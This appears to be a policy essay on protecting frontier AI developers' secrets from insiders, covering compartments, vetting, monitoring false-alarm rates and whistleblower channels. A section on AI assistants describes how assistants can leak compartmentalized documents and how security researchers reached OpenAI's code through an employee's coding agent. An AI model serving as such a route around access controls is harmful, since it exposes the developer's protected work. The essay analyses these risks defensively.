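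That reassignment shows that security work can take engineers away from other projects, in addition to slowing conversations. Will DePue, a researcher who left OpenAI in April 2026, wrote that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security" while competition is so intense. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Details Security Sprint as Reuters Reports Earlier Staff Warnings* (2026) cites Reuters' observation that relatively open research practices help OpenAI and Anthropic recruit people and encourage creative work. These are all plausible reasons for moving slowly on security, but none is backed by a measurement.

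### What other developers do

*Why Google Stores Billions of Lines of Code in a Single Repository* (Potvin and Levenberg, 2016) reports that every full-time engineer at Google could see more than 99% of the files in the company's main repository. This made it easier to reuse code and to fix a problem everywhere at once. Google could still restrict individual files, and did so for some important algorithms, so a company can keep its code in one repository without opening all of it to everyone. Plumb notes, however, that GitHub's permissions apply to whole repositories, so a company that uses GitHub has to move sensitive code into a separate one.

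Google's figure is ten years old and covers the whole company, most of which wasn't training frontier models. But it does show that a very large engineering organization could restrict a small part of its code without giving up the benefits of sharing the rest.

Anthropic was restricting access to training techniques before its 2024 plans for compartments. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, said on the *Dwarkesh Podcast* in August 2023 that the company shared its "compute multipliers", techniques that make training more efficient, only with people who needed to know about them. Outsiders don't know how strictly the company applied this rule or what researchers thought of it.

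Smaller companies can rely more on perimeter security. Safe Superintelligence, the startup Ilya Sutskever founded after leaving OpenAI, has asked job candidates to leave their phones in a signal-blocking container before entering its offices, The Wall Street Journal reported in 2025. The company has a few dozen employees, and most of them probably need to know most things, so internal compartments would be of little use. It was probably also hard for xAI to avoid giving Xuechen Li wide access when he joined as one of its first engineers. Companies get into difficulty when they grow a hundredfold but keep the permissions they had with 20 employees.

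### Wartime Los Alamos

The Manhattan Project used both narrow and broad access. General Leslie Groves, who ran it, wanted each person to know only what their job required. At Oak Ridge, tens of thousands of people helped enrich uranium, and most of them didn't know what it was for. Groves wanted compartments at the Los Alamos laboratory too, but its director, Robert Oppenheimer, argued that scientists there couldn't solve the problem without talking to each other. Oppenheimer held a weekly colloquium where members of the scientific staff could hear about the whole project.

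Los Alamos scientists gave up much of their contact with the outside world in exchange for fairly free discussion inside the site. Censors read the mail, staff needed permission to travel, and families lived on the site. RAND's ISL5 includes some of the same restrictions, such as possible on-site housing, but adds strict internal compartments.

The discussion proved useful in 1944, when Emilio Segrè's group found that plutonium made in reactors emitted too many stray neutrons for the planned design, in which a gun would fire one piece of plutonium into another. The bomb would have blown itself apart too early. Someone who didn't know how the gun worked would have taken Segrè's measurement for a minor fact about a metal. That summer, Oppenheimer reorganized the laboratory around implosion, which uses explosives to squeeze a ball of plutonium. The change drew on people who understood neutrons,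 explosives, metals and computation.

Richard Feynman gave something close to a before-and-after measurement in a 1975 lecture about his time at Los Alamos. A group of young soldiers there ran calculations on punched-card machines without knowing what the calculations were for, and completed three problems in nine months. After Oppenheimer got permission to tell them what they were working on, they completed nine problems in three months, which is nine times the rate.

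This number is a poor guide for AI developers. Feynman took charge of the group at about the same time, the soldiers found a way to run several problems at once, and he was recalling events from 30 years earlier. But his explanation, that people who understand a task find better ways to do it, is plausible. Leo Szilard told Congress after the war that compartments had delayed the project by about 18 months. Szilard had fought with Groves throughout, so his estimate isn't neutral, but he didn't oppose all secrecy. In 1940 he had pressed Fermi not to publish, to keep the work secret from Germany.

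The Soviet Union had spies inside Los Alamos. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who came with the British mission, worked on implosion and gave the Soviets a detailed description of the plutonium bomb in 1945. Theodore Hall, a physicist still in his teens when he arrived, separately passed on information about implosion. David Greenglass, an Army machinist, supplied sketches of molds for the explosives. The first Soviet bomb, tested in 1949, closely followed the American plutonium design, and historians often estimate that spying saved the Soviet Union a year or two.

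Groves's compartments would have helped only partly. Fuchs worked on implosion, so he would have needed to know the most valuable secret under any sensible division of the work. Greenglass wasn't on the scientific staff and had no place at the colloquium, but his job still gave him something worth stealing. Compartments could have kept Fuchs from learning as much about other parts of the project, and they would have made it harder for Soviet scientists to check one source's account against another's.

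So Los Alamos gives some support to each side. The project succeeded quickly with open discussion among its scientists, but it lost its main secret within a few months of solving the problem. Whether the openness was worth the leak depends on how much compartments would have slowed the work. If they had delayed it by a year, the war would have ended before the bomb was ready.

French-Owen wrote that OpenAI had started out like Los Alamos, as a group of scientists and tinkerers at the edge of what was known. The comparison fits the science better than the security. Nobody at Los Alamos could resign and take the work to a rival laboratory across town, and most of the staff expected to go home when the war ended. An AI developer that copied the Los Alamos colloquium without the guarded site would get the research benefits but very little of the protection.

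### How AI assistants can undo compartments

For years, large codebases were partly protected by how confusing they were. An employee with permission to read a million files might never have found the ten that mattered. AI assistants remove much of this protection without changing anyone's permissions. AsiaOne makes this point about OpenAI's monorepo, which was once dense enough to deter some would-be thieves but can now be searched by AI agents.

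An assistant can weaken compartments in at least three ways:

- It may have wider access than the person using it. If the assistant can read both ALPINE and SUMMIT and doesn't check who is asking, Dr. Chen could receive part of the recipe in answer to an innocent question.
- It may have exactly the user's access and still find things that the user never would have, including documents that someone shared too widely years ago.
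- The company may have trained it on restricted documents. It is very hard to give a trained model different memories for different users.

A criminal case illustrates the second of these. In October 2026 federal agents arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, an OpenAI engineer, and charged him with hiding a recording device in an executive conference room. According to a court filing that AsiaOne describes, Alfozan also used an internal AI tool to find documents about executives' visits to Saudi Arabia and about who was likely to meet Saudi ministers. He has pleaded not guilty, the Chinese outlet Ifeng reported in November. Compartments drawn only around algorithmic insights wouldn't have covered these documents, which concerned travel and meetings.

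Assistants also increase what an outsider can reach through one employee's account. In July 2026, researchers at the security startup Hacktron took over an OpenAI employee's account and reached the monorepo through the coding agent connected to it. This took them less than 72 hours, Plumb reports. They proposed one harmless code change to demonstrate their access, stopped without reading OpenAI's source code, and told the company, which fixed its part of the problem within about 14 hours.

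The basic remedy is to treat the assistant as another insider. Erik Avakian, a security adviser whom Plumb interviewed, recommends giving each agent its own identity, only the permissions its job requires, and short-lived credentials. A developer can also make the assistant check the user's permissions before it answers, or run a separate copy in each compartment. RAND's ISL2 already calls for control over which insights go into training data, and at ISL4 developers may not use coding assistants that send sensitive insights to an outside company.

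These remedies bring back the original problem, since an assistant confined to SUMMIT has no more access to the recipe than Dr. Chen does. One possible workaround is to have an assistant inside ALPINE draft answers to her questions, with a member of the compartment checking each one. That could cut a week's wait to an hour. But answers that are harmless individually can together reveal a secret. Twenty yes-or-no answers are enough to pick out one possibility from about a million, so the checker would have to consider all her earlier questions as well as the latest one. Human go-betweens have the same weakness, although they tire of questions, which limits how many they answer.

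### Measuring the slowdown

A developer that plans to introduce compartments could estimate their effect on research by introducing them in stages. It could randomly divide ten research teams into two groups, compartmentalize one group now and the other six months later, and compare their output in the meantime. Suppose each group had been adding ten useful techniques to the main training recipe every six months. If the first group falls to seven and the second to nine, compartments probably account for about two of the first group's drop of three, since the second group fell by one without them.

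Ten teams are too few for a precise answer, and the groups would affect each other. Teams with open access would also suffer when restricted teams stopped talking to them, so the comparison would underestimate the harm from restricting access. The developer should therefore also record things that happen more often than major discoveries, such as how long researchers wait for answers from other teams, how long engineers take to find the cause of a failed run, and how often two teams unknowingly run the same experiment. Changes in these measures would show up within weeks.

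The count of techniques is also flawed, because one important technique can matter more than 20 small ones. A better measure is how much less computation the company needs each quarter to reach the same level of performance, compared with the computing power it uses for experiments. That figure exists only for the company as a whole, so it can't easily separate the two groups of teams, but it would show whether local delays together slowed the company's progress.

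OpenAI may already have much of the data for a simpler study. It introduced tents in 2024 and later loosened them, and its records should show when people joined each project and when their experiments ran. If teams solved problems more slowly under the strict version and sped up again under the looser one, that would be fairly good evidence that the tents caused the delay, particularly if projects without tents showed no such pattern.

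Any such study would need to measure protection as well as speed. The simplest measure of protection is the number of people and AI agents that can open the documents describing each important technique. If a developer cut this number from 3,000 to 100 and failed runs took 2% longer to fix, it would have little reason to restore the earlier access. If going from 100 to 20 made those fixes take 30% longer, the developer would need to believe that a capable state wanted that particular technique to justify the cut.

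## Can research staff be vetted and monitored like cleared staff?

Some people have to work inside even a developer's smallest compartments. For defense contractors, the government decides which people can do that work and keeps checking on them afterwards. An AI developer can copy some of this, but it recruits from a largely international pool of researchers and can't investigate them as a government would.

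### What a clearance investigation examines

The traditional questionnaire for a security clearance, the SF-86, runs to more than 100 pages. Applicants list where they have lived, studied and worked for the past ten years, and name people who can confirm it. They also describe their relatives, foreign contacts, travel, debts, drug use and arrests. Lying on the form is a crime. Investigators check the answers against police, court and credit records and government databases. For a top secret clearance, they normally also interview the applicant and people who know them, and some agencies add a lie-detector test.

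A private company can't order one of these investigations on its own. A contractor may request a clearance only for an employee whose job requires classified information, and federal rules forbid it from building a pool of cleared staff for future needs. The company also needs its own approval, which requires a sponsor and a review of any foreign ownership. A training method that a developer invented with its own money usually isn't classified, so knowing it doesn't qualify an employee for a clearance. Developers with military customers can get clearances for staff on those contracts, but not for everyone who works on the next model.

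With a candidate's written permission, a commercial screening firm can confirm their identity, degrees and past jobs and look for convictions, but it can't search intelligence files. Federal law also bars most private employers from using lie detectors to screen applicants.

### Who a citizens-only rule would remove

Frontier developers don't publish the share of their researchers who are foreign nationals. The available figures measure related things:

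- The think tank Carnegie China studied 10,280 researchers with papers at the 2025 NeurIPS conference for Carnegie Endowment's *Who's Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?* (2026). Nearly 60% took their first degree in China and 13% in the US, according to Ifeng's summary of a Washington Post article.
- The same summary cites an analysis by The Economist, which found that 15% of the contributors to OpenAI's GPT-5 had a degree from a Chinese university. A leaked list suggested that half of Meta's original superintelligence team came from China.
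- About 70% of full-time graduate students in AI-related fields at American universities come from abroad, according to EIG's *H-1B Workers are Critical for AI Dominance*.
- Katrina Mulligan of OpenAI's national security team said in April 2026 that only half of the world's top 300 AI researchers were American. Slashdot's *Saudi OpenAI Employee's Arrest Revives Fears US Tech Companies Are Hiring Spies* (2026) quotes The Washington Post on this.

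None of these figures measures the share of non-citizens at a frontier developer. The Carnegie sample includes people working in China, and many researchers who came to the US as students have since become citizens. Suppose 300 of a developer's 500 researchers came from abroad, and 100 of those have become citizens. A citizens-only rule would remove the other 200, or 40% of the research staff. Requiring full clearances would remove more, because some citizens would fail the investigation or refuse to go through it.

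Those 200 people would leave with everything they knew, and some would probably go to Chinese companies, which can now offer work close to the frontier. A rule meant to keep knowledge from reaching China could therefore send some of it there. Carnegie Endowment (2025) found that the vast majority of the leading Chinese researchers in its sample were still at American institutions after six years (87 people, 41 of them in companies). But the share of top researchers working in the US fell from 46.4% in 2022 to 34.2% in 2025, while China's share rose from 27.1% to 40.6%, according to The Information's *China Leads U.S. in Top AI Talent, Study Finds*.

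In June 2026, the Commerce Department put two Anthropic models under export controls that covered all foreign persons, including those in the US. Anthropic couldn't screen its users by nationality, so it suspended access worldwide and also cut off its foreign staff, according to Just Security, a law and policy journal. The department lifted the controls on June 30, after two weeks of negotiation. Export rules normally don't count green card holders as foreign persons, so a citizens-only rule would probably have cut off more of Anthropic's staff.

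Some people in the industry still want to treat research staff more like cleared staff. After an arrest at OpenAI in October, Palmer Luckey, who runs the weapons maker Anduril, and the investor Shaun Maguire argued for hiring US citizens. Matt Sheehan, an analyst at Carnegie, has argued that the benefits of Chinese talent far outweigh the risk of espionage, according to The Star's *In the AI race, Chinese talent still drives American research* (2025). The article acknowledges that the fear of theft is reasonable, but its example is a hacker's 2023 breach of OpenAI's internal messages, which a hiring rule would not have prevented.

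Citizenship is also a crude guide to loyalty. A US citizenship requirement would have kept the Soviet spy Klaus Fuchs out of Los Alamos, but not Theodore Hall or David Greenglass, who also spied for the Soviet Union there and were both born in New York.

### What the law allows

US law treats citizenship and national origin separately. The Immigration and Nationality Act limits when an employer may prefer citizens in hiring and firing. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act forbids discrimination by national origin, the country a person or their family comes from, and also protects people on temporary visas.

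| Status | Can get a full clearance? | "Foreign person" under export rules? | Protected against a preference for citizens? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US citizen, including naturalized | Yes | No | Yes |
| Green card holder | No | No | Yes, unless they put off applying for citizenship |
| Refugee or person with asylum | No | No | Yes |
| Temporary visa holder | No | Yes | Not by this federal law |

Turning away everyone on a temporary visa, which the last row might seem to allow, would be risky in California because state regulations forbid discrimination by immigration status unless federal immigration law requires it. Turning away only Chinese visa holders would also invite a claim under Title VII. The federal ban on preferring citizens covers hiring and firing. It is less clear whether it stops a company from hiring someone and then keeping them out of a compartment, though Title VII does cover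 assignments.

Both federal laws have security exceptions, but only the government can trigger them. An employer may hire only citizens when a law, regulation, executive order or government contract requires it, and may turn away someone who can't get a clearance the job legally requires. A developer that decides on its own that certain nationalities are too dangerous has no such exception, which is why Harris and Harris want an executive order.

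Even a company subject to export controls can be sued for restricting hiring by immigration status. In 2023 the Justice Department sued SpaceX for allegedly refusing to hire refugees and people with asylum. SpaceX had said that export rules allowed it to hire only citizens and green card holders. The department dropped the case in 2025, so no court ruled on the allegation.

Employers have much more freedom to ask about conduct. A developer can ask every candidate about outside jobs, investments and dealings with foreign governments, and ask employees again each year. Linwei Ding founded a company in China while he worked at Google, so asking about outside work, and doing some checking, would have been more useful than asking about his citizenship.

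### What developers do now

AI developers have recently hired people who used to do this work for the government. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) summarizes a Financial Times investigation from November. OpenAI has hired from the CIA, and its head of corporate security spent nearly 24 years at the FBI. Anthropic has recruited from the intelligence agencies for "internal risk" jobs that involve watching its own staff, and told the newspaper that it uses strict vetting and insider-risk monitoring. At Meta, even senior vice-presidents need approval to visit the building where the superintelligence team works.

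Anthropic also warned investors before its stock market listing that people had tried to get jobs there under false identities. Ordinary screening catches this well. North Korean IT workers have gotten remote jobs at many American companies by posing as someone else. An employer that checks documents in person stops most of them without learning anything about a candidate's loyalties.

The companies search for leakers too, though the known cases mostly involve leaks to the press. Meta said in February 2025 that it had fired about 20 people for sharing confidential information outside the company. A year later, The Information reported that OpenAI's security staff gave news stories to a special version of ChatGPT that could search internal messages and documents and suggest who had seen the leaked information. Business Insider reported that in 2025 xAI told the staff who help train its Grok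 chatbot to install software that recorded the websites and applications they used.

These reports don't say how often any of this catches someone, or how often it accuses the wrong person.

### The recorder in OpenAI's conference room

Abdulrahman Alfozan, the OpenAI engineer whom federal agents arrested on October 9, 2026, would probably have passed an ordinary background check. According to *An FBI arrest revives fears that U.S. tech companies are hiring spies* (Dwoskin, Duncan and colleagues, 2026), he had studied at MIT, worked at Meta and lived in the US for more than a decade, and he held a green card. He was also a part-time partner in a venture fund focused on the Middle East, and said on a podcast that he belonged to a group that advised Saudi organizations. A government investigator would have asked about these ties, but Alfozan hadn't hidden them, and many harmless people have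 similar ones.

ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026) describes the allegations in the criminal complaint. On September 30, OpenAI found a recorder hidden in toilet paper and plugged into a USB port behind a conference room's television. Footage from elsewhere in the office showed the employee, Alfozan, near the room about half a dozen times that month, although he had no permission to use it. OpenAI then installed a camera, which filmed him entering and checking behind the television. He had also used an internal tool to look up meeting rooms, their capacities and calendars. OpenAI said it had no indication that he improperly accessed or took model weights, source code or customer data.

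Alfozan has pleaded not guilty to one count of intercepting conversations, which carries up to five years in prison. Vince Chhabria, the judge who sentenced Ding, set the trial for January 20, 2027 (Constantin, 2026, *Ex-OpenAI engineer in bugging case faces January trial*). Prosecutors haven't charged Alfozan with espionage, but they say he was in frequent contact with a member of the Saudi royal family. AsiaOne reports that this person was trying to recruit him for an AI venture.

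On November 24 another judge, Alex Tse, approved his release on a $1 million bond and said, "There is no spy story that we are talking about right now," according to Deccan Chronicle's *US Judge Orders Release of Saudi Engineer in OpenAI Case* (2026). His lawyer stated in a motion that prosecutors had acknowledged finding no new evidence that he stole trade secrets or acted as a Saudi agent. Prosecutors replied that the motion was based on the mistaken assumption that the investigation was over, Ifeng reports.

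If the allegations are true, a physical discovery and some cameras worked as controls, much as they might have at a defense contractor. Limits on who can open a file would not have stopped someone from recording a meeting. The case is weaker evidence for monitoring computer activity, because thousands of office workers look up meeting rooms every day and doing so seems suspicious only in hindsight.

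### Why most alarms would be false

Suppose a developer has 3,000 staff, three of whom are malicious insiders. It buys monitoring software that catches 80% of malicious insiders and wrongly flags 2% of everyone else. This sounds like an accurate system, but because nearly everyone is innocent, most of the people it flags will be too:

- True alarms: 3 × 0.80 = 2.4
- False alarms: 2,997 × 0.02 ≈ 60
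- Chance that a flagged person is malicious: 2.4 / 62.4 ≈ 4%

If research work is so varied that the software wrongly flags 6% of innocent staff, there are about 180 false alarms, and the chance that an alarm is true falls to 1.3%. For even half of the alarms to be true, the software could wrongly flag only about 0.08% of innocent staff, or roughly one person in 1,250.

Repeating the test makes this worse. If the software flags 2% of innocent staff at random each month, within a year it will have flagged about 21% of them at least once, or more than 640 people.

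Focusing on foreign nationals doesn't make the system work. Suppose 1,200 of the 3,000 staff are foreign nationals and, to take an extreme case, all three malicious insiders are among them. With a 2% false-alarm rate, software that monitored only those 1,200 people would still produce about 24 false alarms and 2.4 true ones. A citizens-only rule would remove 1,197 innocent people along with the three insiders. If one of the insiders were a citizen, neither measure would catch that person.

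The number three is hypothetical, and nobody outside the companies knows a realistic one. But the problem exists for any rare offense, including bank fraud. Banks cope with it partly because they can resolve false alarms easily. If software flags a teller's transaction, a colleague can compare the ledger with the cash drawer and often clear the teller the same day.

An investigator can check a bank teller's cash drawer but has no equivalent check for a researcher who opened 400 unfamiliar files. The investigator has to ask why the researcher wanted them, and the researcher will usually give a plausible explanation involving an experiment. At 40 hours per case, 60 false alarms take 2,400 hours, a little more than one person's working year. With 180 false alarms, the developer needs three or four investigators who understand the research well enough to judge these explanations.

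### Why a researcher is harder to model than a teller

A bank has many tellers doing the same job with the same software, and each one handles thousands of similar transactions a year. Monitoring software can compare a teller's activity with their own history and with their colleagues' activity, so a teller who reopens closed accounts every Friday stands out.

Researchers have few colleagues doing comparable work, and their own work changes as their ideas change. Someone who moves from training data to model architecture may suddenly start reading a new part of the code, copying large files and working until three in the morning before a big run. A thief preparing to leave might do the same things, and so might an honest employee who is about to resign and wants to finish a project.

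AI agents make staff activity even harder to interpret. If an agent uses a researcher's account to search 10,000 files overnight, the logs may show more reading than any human could do in that time. Even if agents have their own identities, the developer still has to work out whether the researcher had a good reason for the request.

A developer can do better by watching for specific acts instead of unusual people. Copying model weights and uploading source code to a personal cloud account are rare and hard to justify. A rule against such uploads would work equally well however unusual a researcher's habits are.

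Like other controls on files, monitoring does not stop staff from disclosing information in conversation. It may still deter some people who overestimate what it can do, but no one can count the thefts it prevents.

### Staff who might report a danger

Secrecy and monitoring can also frighten people who have something important to report. OpenAI's former exit agreements are the best-known case. In May 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that the company had told departing staff to sign a lifelong promise not to criticize it, and that those who refused could lose shares they had already earned. The agreement also forbade them to mention that it existed. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who worried about the company's approach to safety, refused to sign and expected to lose most of his family's wealth. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company had never taken back anyone's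 earned shares and that the clause allowing it to do so should not have existed. OpenAI then released most former staff from the promise. A couple of months later, Anthropic admitted that some of its own severance agreements had contained similar promises not to criticize the company, and dropped them.

These agreements protected the company's reputation more than its training methods. But a researcher can't always tell whether a company is keeping something secret to protect its reputation or its technology. Leopold Aschenbrenner said the "leak" OpenAI fired him for was a document about safety and security that he had shared with three outside researchers for comments. He also thought his memo criticizing the company's security had played a part, which OpenAI denied. Whoever was right, a colleague with similar worries might have decided to keep quiet.

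California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, bars frontier developers from punishing certain employees for telling the state attorney general, federal authorities or their own managers about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel, give each person who files a report monthly updates, and pass reports to their directors every quarter.

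The law's main weakness is that it covers only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer in another role who finds a problem may have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which covers reports of illegal conduct. The law also sets a high threshold for catastrophic risk, roughly more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage from a single incident.

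Anthropic's 2026 Responsible Scaling Policy applies more widely within the company. It promises staff an anonymous way to report possible breaches of the policy and protection from retaliation, and says that non-disparagement clauses will not stop people from raising safety concerns. These are the company's own promises, and it can revise them.

Security staff have good reason to support these channels, because colleagues are often the best at detecting an insider. In the 2024 survey by the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners, tips uncovered 43% of the frauds, about three times as many as internal audits, and more than half of the tips came from employees. Fraud differs from leaking an idea, but a teammate who hears someone boast about a side job has information that monitoring software won't collect.

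A reporting channel only helps if somebody acts on the reports. According to AsiaOne, OpenAI staff warned senior leaders and the board about lax security, and some came away thinking that management cared more about keeping up with competitors than about security.

Monitoring and anonymous reporting can also conflict. If a developer records everything staff type, it can probably find out who wrote an anonymous complaint. Monitoring software may also fail to distinguish a safety researcher gathering documents for the attorney general from a thief. The developer could have an outside firm run the reporting channel, allow reports from personal devices, and keep its leak investigators away from both. Trade secret law already protects people who disclose a secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer solely to report a suspected violation of law.

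### Travel limits in China

Chinese authorities have reportedly used the cruder control of keeping people in the country. The Wall Street Journal reported in early 2025 that officials had told leading AI researchers and executives to avoid visiting the US, partly in case they revealed secrets. The Information reported soon after that DeepSeek's parent company was holding some employees' passports. In March 2026 the Financial Times reported that China had stopped two founders of Manus, an AI startup that Meta had agreed to buy, from leaving while it reviewed the sale. All of this comes from press reports, so outsiders can't tell how many researchers the limits affect.

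US defense practice has a milder version. People with clearances have to report foreign travel, and under RAND's fourth level, staff at AI developers would have to seek approval for it. A private American employer can ask for notice of foreign trips and forbid staff to take work laptops on them, but taking passports to stop staff from leaving could be a crime.

China's travel limits have had little visible effect in the data. Among NeurIPS authors with a Chinese first degree, the share working in China rose from 57% in 2022 to 69%, according to Ifeng. But most of that period came before the first reports of travel limits, and Chinese companies had much better jobs to offer by the end of it. China is also trying to attract foreign scientists with a new visa and large grants, but The Straits Times' *In race with US, China struggles to recruit foreign AI researchers* (2026) reports little success.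 Language and pay may explain most of this, though a reputation for holding passports probably makes recruiting harder.

### What evidence would settle it

A developer could measure its detection rate by secretly asking trusted employees to copy harmless planted files in realistic ways, then counting how often the monitoring team noticed. If the team caught 32 of 40 staged thefts, the true rate for thefts of that kind would probably be between about 65% and 90%. This estimate would be much better than a vendor's figure. The most widely used public test data for monitoring software, from Carnegie Mellon University, describe an invented company with invented insiders.

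The developer should also count false alarms in the same period, record how many hours each took to resolve, and check whether foreign staff were flagged disproportionately. If monitors flagged foreign researchers at three times the rate of their colleagues without finding more violations, the extra flags would create grievances and legal risk without producing evidence. Staged thefts can't measure leaks through conversation, so even a very good score would leave the largest gap untested.

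The effect on recruitment and departures is easier to study. A developer could introduce stricter vetting in stages, as with compartments, and compare the numbers of resignations, declined offers and reports through the safety channel. A fall in reports could mean fewer problems or more fear of reporting, so the developer would also need an anonymous survey.

Anthropic may already have the best data on the effects of restricting access by nationality. For part of June 2026, its foreign staff couldn't use two of its models, though their American colleagues could. The company should be able to tell from its records how much this slowed each team and whether any of the people it cut off started looking for another job.
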